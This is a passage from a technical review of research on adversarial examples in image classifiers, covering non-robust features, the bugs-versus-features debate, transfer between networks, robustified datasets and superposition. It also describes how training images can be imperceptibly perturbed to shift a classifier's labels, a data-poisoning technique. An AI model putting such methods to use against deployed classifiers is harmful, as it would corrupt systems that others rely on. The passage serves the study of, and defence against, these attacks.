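4. Replace the correct label with the target. A picture of a dog that the network now labels "ship" enters the new training set as a ship.
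5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with random labels. Yet a network trained on it labelled 63.3% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. If the perturbations had been quirks of the first network, the second would have learned patterns that clean photographs don't contain, and its accuracy should have been close to 10%.

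In a second version, the target was always the next label in the dataset's list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". A network that learned from what people see in these images would call every bird in the test set a cat and get nothing right. The new network labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly and gave only 16.2% the next label in the list. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a model made robust by adversarial training, which attacks the training images afresh at every step. A network trained on those images labelled only 5.8% of the test images correctly and gave 65.5% the next label.

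The effect was stronger on ImageNet photographs in nine animal groups, where random targets gave 87.9% accuracy and fixed targets gave 64.4%. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.24% on tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a test for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

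Nakkiran pointed out that, because class names are arbitrary, the fixed-target result implies someone could alter training images imperceptibly, leave all their labels correct, and still make the trained classifier give a shifted label 43.7% of the time.

### Could something else have taught the network?

When target labels are chosen at random, visible features can leak into the training set. Suppose a perturbation towards "airplane" makes pictures very slightly bluer. Blueness is a robust feature, since no small change can turn a green picture blue. But the original contents of the pictures are unrelated to their random labels, so a model can learn to associate even a trace of extra blue with the label "airplane".

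Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a linear model on only ten features from a robust linear classifier. With random targets, the model labelled 23.5% of the clean test images correctly. With fixed targets, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The matching total for the random-target result is 63.3% on CIFAR-10, not the 88% Goh uses, which is the ImageNet result. Leakage could therefore account for over a third of the random-target accuracy, or a quarter of the part above guessing, and perhaps more, since Goh tried only linear features. Ilyas and colleagues' own control is consistent with this. When they used a robust model to make perturbations towards random targets, the new network still reached 25.2%.

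The fixed-target result is therefore better evidence, although the number is lower. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that concern about leakage was one of their main reasons for designing the fixed-target experiment. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so leakage may have raised their figures too.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the training images. He removed every image it had labelled correctly and trained a new network on the remaining 18,768, using the first network's labels. The new network reached 49.7% test accuracy. In another experiment, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits assigned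 digits to pictures of clothing. A second network, trained only on the clothing with those labels, recognised 91.04% of real digits.

Wallace concluded that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs. The labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about what it learned. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but deny that it is a rival explanation. For example, a half-trained network may label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear on green backgrounds. A second network can learn from that mistake to associate green with frogs, and the association holds often enough to be useful. This kind of distillation works only if the first network's errors reflect predictive patterns. If imitation alone were enough, training on any set of images labelled by the first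 network should work, but Nakkiran had found a set for which it did not.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with adversarial examples he had built to fool one network without transferring to others. The new network trained on them labelled 2.5% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 23.7% when he used ordinary PGD. It gave 75.9% of the images the label after the correct one in the list. The network had learned from the visible content of the training images, because the perturbations contained nothing else useful.

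Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. A new network trained on ordinary PGD examples reached an accuracy of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. A network trained on examples built by Nakkiran's method reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. An attack can therefore succeed without exploiting any pattern that helps to classify photographs, and an example produced this way is called an adversarial bug.

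Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD also weaken one of the original claims. Ilyas and colleagues found that the new network followed the perturbations more often than the visible content. In Nakkiran's version, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it followed the visible content more often (40.4% against 23.7%). The network still learned something from the perturbations, since one that relied on visible content alone would get almost nothing right. But whether networks rely more on non-robust features evidently depends on the set-up.

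Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel, little more than one brightness level, was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

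The fragility came from memorising the wrong labels. A network has to change its output sharply over a short distance to label one black square "white" and its near neighbours "black". When Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network had not yet fitted the errors and was robust. The experiment shows that overfitting alone can cause adversarial examples, but it doesn't measure how much overfitting contributes to them in photographs.

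Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise. A footnote in the original paper had allowed for other causes and cited Nakkiran's examples. They had argued that fixing bugs alone can't eliminate adversarial examples, because a network without bugs would still use fragile patterns that predict the label. That claim is weaker than the paper's title, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features."

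### Why perturbations transfer

Non-robust features offer a simple explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn some of the same fragile patterns from similar data, a perturbation that imitates those patterns will fool both. Tsipras and colleagues had already noticed this in their artificial dataset, where every highly accurate classifier has to use the weak features, so the same shift in those features fools them all.

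To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with their ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five data points are weak evidence of a correlation, but Engstrom and colleagues found that the same trend holds for Nakkiran's examples, which don't transfer to other models and can't be used to train an accurate one.

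Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost at right angles. The networks could still share features, which should make their gradients similar, because almost perpendicular gradients can overlap far more than random directions do. In 150,528 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003. Gradients with a similarity of 0.05 would look perpendicular, yet a step along one would affect the other network nearly twenty times as much as a random step. An overlap that small could also help explain why transfer between ImageNet networks needs such large perturbations.

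Whether adversarial examples transfer between networks seems to depend more on how the networks learn than on their architecture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labelled images, but badly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Part of this difference came from the way they built the attack. When they attacked a network trained without labels using its own training loss, the resulting images lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack on the same network, which pushed its internal description of the image away from that of the original, lowered the classifier's accuracy to 33.2%.

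*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarial examples transferred weakly between standard classifiers and more strongly among robust ones, which were also sensitive to similar parts of the input. This is hard to explain if shared non-robust features cause all transfer, because adversarial training discourages networks from using those features and should therefore reduce transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a possible reason. Many different fragile patterns may predict "dog" equally well, so two standard networks can learn different ones, while robust features vary less between networks. Robust models still make mistakes when perturbations are allowed to be large enough to alter those common features, and they may then fail on the same inputs.

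### Are these features real?

The formal definition of a useful non-robust feature includes features whose predictive part is robust. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out that one can construct such a feature by adding a robust, useful feature to a fragile, useless one. The sum still correlates with the label, but an attacker can destroy that correlation by changing the useless part. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition "vacuous", because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data.

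Engstrom and colleagues concede the point about the definition but not about their experiments. With fixed targets, an attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate a bird in an image now labelled "cat", so the new network would learn the wrong rule and fail on the test set. It didn't fail, so the perturbations must have contained something predictive. Goh agrees that the experiment makes this distinction but says that finding a definition that captures it is an open problem. He also found what looks like a genuine example of a useful, fragile feature in CIFAR-10's frogs and trucks. None of the main directions in which the pictures vary was both useful and fragile, but he combined many weak, fragile ones into a single feature that was, much as in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues.

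Li and colleagues object on different grounds. They argue that a real feature should be useful however a network learns, not only when it learns from labels. They tried three self-supervised methods, which train on images without labels. One matches altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), another fills in hidden patches, and the third, a diffusion model, removes added noise. They then measured how accurately a simple linear classifier could identify an image's class from the network's internal features. They used images built to contain only robust or only non-robust features, and divided each accuracy by the accuracy with ordinary images.

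| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Hidden patches | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Their figures show that these patterns are hard to learn without labels, but not that the patterns fail to predict the class. The visible content of these images has little to do with their labels, and a network that has to fill in missing patches gains almost nothing from a faint pattern that barely affects any pixel. Different training methods also appear to find different fragile patterns in the same photographs. When Li and colleagues extracted the patterns from a contrastively trained network instead, they were useful for contrastive learning, at 60.0%, but nearly useless for training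 with labels, at 18.7%.

A pattern can be real and still mislead in particular cases. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard model alone classified 10.0% of them correctly, and the robust model alone 4.3%. They attribute the 4.3% to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. To support this, they removed the fine detail from these photographs, and the standard model then got 31.8% of them right. However, they had chosen only photographs that the standard model got wrong, so any change to the images could only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges moved about a third of the photographs out of the group and a similar number of others into it, as one would expect if many of them were borderline cases.

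When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail onto other photographs, the model gave those photographs the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. Whatever misled the model therefore depended on the rest of the picture, unlike a universal perturbation, which works across many pictures.

### Telling bugs from features

If some adversarial examples are bugs and others use features, it should be possible to count them. Crawford and colleagues do this by asking whether other networks notice the change. For each network they attack, they train four more with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. These four should share the patterns that the data teach, but not the accidents of one training run. Let F(x) be the average of their output probabilities. The score for an adversarial example is then

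distance between F(x) and F(x + δ) / typical distance between F for two clean images with those two labels

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means that the other networks' outputs differ as much as they would between, say, a real dog and a real ship, while a score near 0 means that their outputs hardly change, which marks the example as a bug.

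Crawford and colleagues tested the idea by applying their training augmentations (random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes) to adversarial examples. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. Bugs seem to occupy regions so small that almost any disturbance moves the image out of them.

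They then attacked a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with targeted PGD at four budgets and scored the attacks that succeeded.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks appear to exploit errors in the model (bugs) when each pixel can change by at most 1/255, or one brightness level, but almost none do at the standard budget of 8/255. Exploiting bugs apparently takes smaller perturbations than imitating real patterns in the data (features), but PGD mostly imitates features when the budget is large enough.

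The score probably overstates the number of bugs at small budgets. Suppose an image lies just inside one network's boundary and slightly farther inside those of the other four. A small step along a feature that all five share will fool only the first network, so the example will get a low score. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum. The score also classifies a perturbation as a feature based on whether it affects other networks, so it can't serve as independent evidence that features cause transfer.

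A more telling test is to remove bugs through training. Crawford and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it lowered the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 8/255, robust accuracy was still only 0.6%. The smallest ℓ∞ change that altered the features the networks shared was about 3 brightness levels on average, the same as after ordinary training, while adversarial training raised it to 13. This is good evidence for Engstrom and colleagues' main thesis, because the network had fewer bugs but an attacker with the usual budget could still fool it almost every time.

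### Can a cleaned dataset make a network robust?

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They treated the values in a robust model's last layer before the class scores as the features it relies on. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced matching values in that layer. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Only the features the robust model uses should predict this label, because the others come from the unrelated image. They called the resulting dataset "robustified" and trained a new network on it without any attacks.

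| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images built with a standard model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the images gave the network some robustness, and the third row shows that this required the robust model. But the network remained far less robust than one trained adversarially. Li and colleagues measured a similar 18.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 with AutoAttack, so weak testing doesn't explain the original result. They also found that the robustness depends on details of training. Robust accuracy at that budget was 19.5% with random flips and crops and 8.2% without them.

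At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations more than three times as large, the network trained on robustified images loses almost all its robustness. Crawford and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network under the same attack. Li and colleagues had taken gaps like this as a sign that robust features are not enough and that a network also needs protection against some other weakness. But the successful attacks at 8/255 mostly forged features that other networks trained on the robustified images had also learned. Only 9.6% of these attacks scored below 0.10, whereas most should have had low scores if bugs, the obvious candidate for the other weakness, were responsible.

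To confirm that the non-robust features had come back, Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on robustified images to build another dataset by the same procedure. If the network had relied on robust features, the new images should have resembled the images they were matched to. Instead, they still looked like the unrelated images they started from, as they do when a standard model guides the process.

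Crawford and colleagues explain this by arguing that robust features can contain non-robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* gives the example of a dog, whose overall shape is a robust feature that may include a non-robust one, the texture of its nose. A dataset that preserves the shape will tend to preserve the texture too, and ordinary training can use either. It may therefore be impossible to remove non-robust features from the data without damaging the robust ones.

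On this account, the data contain different features that a network could use, and training determines which ones it learns. *Feature Averaging* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which two networks classify the same data perfectly, but one is much less robust. The labels can affect which kind of network gradient descent finds. Networks trained with two broad classes blended the features of the groups within each class, while networks trained with ten narrower classes kept them separate.

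### Which claims survive

Strong evidence shows that standard attacks imitate predictive patterns in the data, at least for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on labels. Three teams ran the fixed-target experiment and got accuracies of 43.7%, 33.4% and 23.7%. A network that learned only from what people see would score close to zero, and neither leakage nor distillation explains the difference. However, the results vary too much for any one of them to be used as the share of a network's accuracy that comes from non-robust features.

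"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al.) is wrong if read literally, since some adversarial examples are bugs, and these may be common when perturbations are very small. At the perturbation sizes researchers normally use, features matter more, and removing bugs barely helps. Shared features are also the best available explanation of why attacks transfer between networks trained on labels, although standard networks share fewer features than Ilyas and colleagues supposed.

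The idea that robustness can come from the dataset alone has the least support. Training on a robustified dataset does make a network less fragile, but building that dataset requires an adversarially trained model, and the new network gets only a fraction of that model's robustness. None of this work explains why a fragile pattern is so easy to fake once a network has learned it. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so a small change to one feature disturbs others.

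## What happens inside the network during an attack?

An image classifier turns pixels into class scores through many layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. An adversarial perturbation is tiny at the first layer, but by the last layer it has changed the activations enough to change the label. Interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, have proposed that layers are easy to disturb because they represent more features than they have neurons.

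### Features as directions

Treat the activations of a layer as a point h in a space with one dimension per neuron. A common working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in this space and that the activations are a weighted sum of those directions:

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_k f_k

Here f_i is a direction of length 1, and a_i is the strength of feature i in the image. If f₁ stands for fur, a furrier animal moves the activations further along f₁. Ilyas and colleagues would call a_i the feature, since it is a number computed from the image, and f_i describes where the layer stores that number. The assumption has exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the days of the week form a circle inside some language models.

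A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with f_j:

f_j · h = a_j + (the sum of a_i (f_i · f_j) over all other features i)

The first term is the value it needs. The rest is interference from other features, which is zero only if their directions are perpendicular to f_j. An n-dimensional space fits at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than a layer has dimensions, with some interference between them. This is called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, computes the scores of 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 activations, so the directions for those classes can't all be perpendicular.

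Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most images and so cause no interference. Networks can also filter out the remaining interference with a ReLU, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero. Subtracting a small constant first removes weak positive values too.

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and stores 401 features, with their directions spread as evenly as possible. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 or −0.05. Say one feature is gibbon fur, and an ordinary panda photograph contains four of the others, each at strength 1. Together they change the gibbon-fur reading by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, and subtracting 0.2 before the ReLU removes the error.

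An attacker can instead change all 400 features by 0.05, increasing those that overlap positively with gibbon fur and decreasing the rest. The reading rises by

400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1

After the subtraction, the reading is 0.8, although the picture contains no gibbon fur and no feature has changed by more than a twentieth of its usual strength. If the attacker chose the signs of the changes at random, the reading would typically change by only √400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05, which the filter removes. The arithmetic is the same as in the frog-and-truck example, with features in place of pixels.

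Because the directions are spread this evenly, the 400 small changes move the 200 activations almost exactly to where real gibbon fur would have put them. The later layers therefore cannot distinguish the changes from real fur.

How much superposition helps the attacker depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, changing gibbon fur adds only 0.05 to the reading, while changing the other features adds twenty times as much in total. Superposition helps far less under an ℓ2 limit. The best mixture of changes then raises the reading by √(k/m) times as much as changing gibbon fur alone, where k/m is the number of features per dimension. In this example, that factor is 1.4.

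### Toy models

To test this idea, researchers need to know which features a network stores. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, chose the features themselves. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x through a smaller number of neurons and then reproduce it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Without superposition, the first output depends on the inputs through the weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can also change the first output through the other inputs. More training data would not remove these extra weights, because superposition is the best solution for sparse data even when the data is unlimited.

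The networks used more superposition when features were sparser. As superposition increased, attacks with a tenth of the average input's ℓ2 length became more than three times as damaging, and the damage closely tracked the number of features per dimension. But Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They passed 100 features through 20 neurons and trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity. Again, networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide the effect, because sparser inputs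 leave more ReLUs at zero, which blocks the attacker's gradient.

After finding that changing superposition in the toy models changed their vulnerability, they tested whether training against attacks changes superposition. They trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the one pair compared in detail, the network trained on attacks had about half the average overlap between features.

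The number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain a network's vulnerability, however. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Vulnerability also dipped unexpectedly where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of the same number of features are easier to attack than others.

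### Measuring superposition in ResNet18

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, small network that takes the N activations of a layer and converts them into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions:

h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D, with D larger than N

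Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises large values of z or allows only a fixed number of non-zero entries. If the layer stores sparse features in superposition, the learned directions should resemble those features' directions.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet versions of ResNet18 with different levels of robustness. With 8, 16 or 32 active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer features should be easier to describe with a few entries. They could not test whether changing superposition changes robustness, because they had no way to control superposition in ResNet18.

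Reconstruction error is only an indirect measure of superposition, though. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, so its activations may vary in simpler ways that are easier to reconstruct, even if its features overlap as much as before. Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for how anything except superposition could lower the error, but simpler activations might. Shi and colleagues also object that nobody has tested the measure's confounders.

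Gorton and Lewis also counted the active entries during an attack. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if the attack nudges many overlapping features at once. But FGSM raised it only to 128. Since FGSM usually fools undefended networks too, an attack can probably succeed without activating many extra features in those layers.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and got a result that conflicts with the simple account. They estimated the number of features in a layer as

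F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is entry i's share of the total activity. If 50 entries are equally active, F is 50, and if a few dominate, it is lower. In toy models, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value computed from the weights.

Adversarial training sometimes raises F, which suggests that robustness doesn't require less superposition. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, it lowered F by up to half in the early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The increase disappeared in a network a quarter as wide. Small networks for classifying digits and clothing also tended to gain features when separating two classes and lose them when separating ten. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network can become robust by adding features if it has spare capacity, but otherwise has to drop some.

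The two ResNet results may be compatible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Gorton and Lewis's networks may have had little capacity to spare. F also counts features without measuring how harmfully they overlap, and a network could store more features but arrange them more safely. Both measures depend on how well the autoencoder finds the network's real features, which nobody can check directly.

### A formula for the perturbation

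The class scores avoid this problem, because the direction for each class is a row of weights in the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues used this to work out which perturbation to expect from superposition. In their synthetic task, every input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers and computes k class scores from them. Because the researchers know the rule, they can check whether an attack has changed the correct label as well as the network's answer.

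Let w_s be the direction for the original class, w_t the direction for the target, and W_e the matrix that compresses the input. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the two scores by (w_t − w_s) · W_eδ. For a given ℓ2 length, this is largest when

δ is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The trained networks stored the evidence for each class c along nearly the same direction, w_c, that they used to read it. The best attack for changing the prediction from class s to class t therefore changes the evidence for class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s).

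If all the class directions are perpendicular, the dot product of a class's direction with the target direction minus the original direction is zero for every class except the original and the target. The attacker has to add evidence for the target and remove evidence for the original, and by the time the label changes, the new label is correct. With superposition, evidence for unrelated classes can also matter. Suppose a network stores three classes in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the product is 1 for class 2 and −1.41 for class 3, so removing evidence for class 3 works better than adding evidence for class 2. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), the product would be zero and evidence for class 3 would have no effect on the attack, even though the network would still store three classes in two dimensions.

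The formula for this optimum holds for any linear network of this kind, with or without superposition. PGD's close match with the optimum therefore mainly shows that PGD works, and is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that the formula does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

Removing superposition is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Accuracy under attack fell steadily as they increased the number of classes per dimension.

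| Robust accuracy with | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

(The figures for one class per dimension are below 100% presumably because robust accuracy also counts ordinary mistakes and attacks that changed the correct answer.)

Crowding affected robustness far more than the number of classes did, at least in this task. In the table, robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions, but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. This suggests that networks with more features aren't more vulnerable simply because they give the attacker more to exploit.

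### Why the same perturbation can fool two networks

The formula also gives an explanation of transfer. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the dot products are the same, and so is the best perturbation. Two networks that arrange their features differently need different perturbations.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of synthetic data. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its classes in its own way, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, the arrangements became more alike and transfer rose to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

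All the networks in each group had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so in the first group, relying on the same features was not enough to make attacks transfer. The feature-based explanation of transfer may also require that the networks store those features in similar arrangements.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights seem to develop similar patterns of overlap between classes. These patterns had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between networks, and similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie close together. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on 14 million other images, it learned CIFAR-10 almost perfectly and spaced the classes evenly, in an order that varied from run to run. If adversarial examples transfer because networks share overlap patterns, as they propose, the examples should transfer less well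 between networks trained this way.

### Squeezing a vision transformer

To make the test more realistic, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores in transformer image classifiers. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, this layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. They checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of other classes. For example, when an attack made a classifier label a truck as a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

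Excluding the original and target classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, produced a similar pattern without an inserted layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Part of this result follows from the set-up. If a network computes ten scores from two numbers, any change that turns "truck" into "car" has to change the other scores too, in a way determined by the overlaps. Editing the image to replace the truck with a real car would probably change those scores in much the same way. The correlation shows that attacks pass through the crowded layer, but it doesn't show that the crowding is why they succeed.

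Robust accuracy is a more direct test, and it gives superposition less support.

| Dimensions before the scores | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Going from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Among the images that each network labelled correctly when clean, the share it still labelled correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that the vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with clean accuracy. But the figures also show that reducing overlap in the last layer does little to protect a network. Superposition in earlier layers, which this experiment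 didn't measure, could still be responsible.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. They expect superposition to matter most in networks that are short of capacity.

### Does adversarial training drop the non-robust features?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. He used the toy model with 100 features and 20 neurons, but made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6 and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. He called the strong features robust and the weak ones non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the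 two highest levels, a normally trained network kept all 100.

The data almost guarantee this result. The attacker's ℓ2 budget was a tenth of the average input's length, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. When each feature is present a tenth of the time, the budget is about 0.95. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or fake more than twenty of them at once, at full strength. A strong feature has a value of 5.4 to 6 when present, and the same budget can change that value by less than a fifth.

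Dropping the weak features also adds very little to the network's error. Training penalises the squared error, so with a 30-to-1 difference in amplitude, losing a strong feature increases the penalty 900 times as much as losing a weak one. Elimadi acknowledges that the results can be sensitive to the ratio and that his data only approximate the original idea. A non-robust feature is supposed to help predict a label, but this network has no labels to predict. He also chose the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently made networks drop more features.

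His first experiment gets less emphasis but is more informative. In it, all 100 features had the same amplitude and none was inherently more fragile, yet adversarial training still made the network drop more of them. Robustness can therefore reduce superposition even when the data contain no separate class of non-robust features.

### A rival to non-robust features, or an account of their storage?

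Non-robust features are patterns in the data, and superposition is a way of storing patterns in a network, so both explanations can be true. A faint texture that helps identify cats could be non-robust partly because the network stores it in a direction that overlaps with hundreds of others. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction interferes with the decision.

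The explanations differ over what a perturbation contains. If attacks mainly exploit accidental overlaps, a perturbation towards "cat" should consist largely of patterns unrelated to cats, and a new network trained on such images would learn little about real cats. But in the fixed-target experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, new networks learned to classify clean photographs. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks combine features that are useful in their own right. The formula offers some support for this, because the best perturbation includes evidence for the target class along with the side effects. But the experiment works only if that evidence is predictive, as Ilyas and colleagues claimed.

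Accidental overlaps would also produce adversarial bugs, because an attack that relies on one network's particular arrangement fails on others, as in the 5% case. Crawford and colleagues found very few bugs among successful CIFAR-10 attacks at the standard budget of 8/255. If superposition explains most of those attacks, the overlaps must therefore follow patterns in the data that different networks share, which makes the explanation similar to the feature-based one.

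In 2022, Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size. This is another objection to the idea that crowded layers cause fragility, which might lead one to expect the reverse. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because a deep network can spread its features over more layers, so each narrow layer need not store as many.

Current evidence supports non-robust features more strongly than superposition as a main cause of adversarial examples in image classifiers. The experiments on non-robust features used photographs and directly tested what classifiers learn from the perturbations. The best evidence for superposition comes from toy models, and in real networks researchers have only correlations and indirect measures. A decisive experiment would reduce the overlap between features throughout an image classifier without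 changing the features themselves, and then attack the classifier, but nobody has a method for doing that yet.

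## Is this the same as relying on spurious correlations?

Networks also fail without any attacker. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network may learn to rely on grass and then miss a cow on a beach. The correlation between grass and the label "cow" is spurious because grass isn't part of what the label means.

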